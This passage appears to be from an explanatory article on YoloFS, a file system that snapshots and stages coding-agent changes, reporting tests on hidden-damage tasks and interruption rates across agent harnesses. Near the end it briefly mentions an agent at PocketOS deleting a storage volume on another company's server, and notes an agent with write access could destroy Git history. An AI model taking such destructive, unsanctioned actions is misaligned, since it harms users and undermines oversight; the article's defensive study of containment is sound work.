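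YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and reports to the agent which files have changed. If the agent sees a deletion it didn't intend, it can return to the previous snapshot. For accesses that can't be undone, such as reading a private key, YoloFS blocks the process and prompts the user about that path.

To test this, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a linter, which checks code for mistakes, deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the code it had packaged. In some tasks the agent could have found the problem by reading a script, and in three the command was a compiled program without source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

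Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 prevented the damage in one of the 11 tasks, by examining the program and asking the user. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, although the prompt had not told it to look for any. In the other three, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. A deployment script copied `src` to another directory and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The original files were still on the disk, so a user could have rejected the change.

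These results show that it helps to tell an agent what its command did, but the setting was very favourable because two deleted files are easy to notice in a project of 20 lines. A real build may change thousands of files, and an agent or a person could easily miss `src/auth.py` among them.

The researchers measured the cost with 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

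| Harness | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions for Claude Code users but did no better than Codex, whose sandbox already lets most commands run without asking. The count includes only the times the agent had to wait for the user, so it omits the final review, which is where Ana has to pay the most attention when changes are staged. If she commits everything without reading it, she is in the same position as with approval prompts, except that the agent has had a chance to catch its own mistakes.

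YoloFS adds little delay. On a series of real changes to the Linux kernel's code, it was as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. It runs only on Linux and needs its own kernel component, so most developers would not yet install it on a work computer.

Staging would help with OpenAI's Prettier example too. YoloFS records every change, including changes to files that Git ignores, so the altered copy would appear in Ana's review. Her editor runs outside YoloFS and would keep using the original until she committed. A development server that Ana started herself wouldn't show the agent's work until then either, which can be a nuisance.

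Git offers some of this protection without new software. Ana can commit before each session and look at the differences afterwards. But Git can't restore files it never stored, such as a local database or a `.env` file with passwords, and an agent with write access to `.git` can destroy the history.

A file system can hold back only changes to files. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume on another company's server. To stage a deletion like that, the server would have to keep the deleted volume for a while and let the customer restore it.
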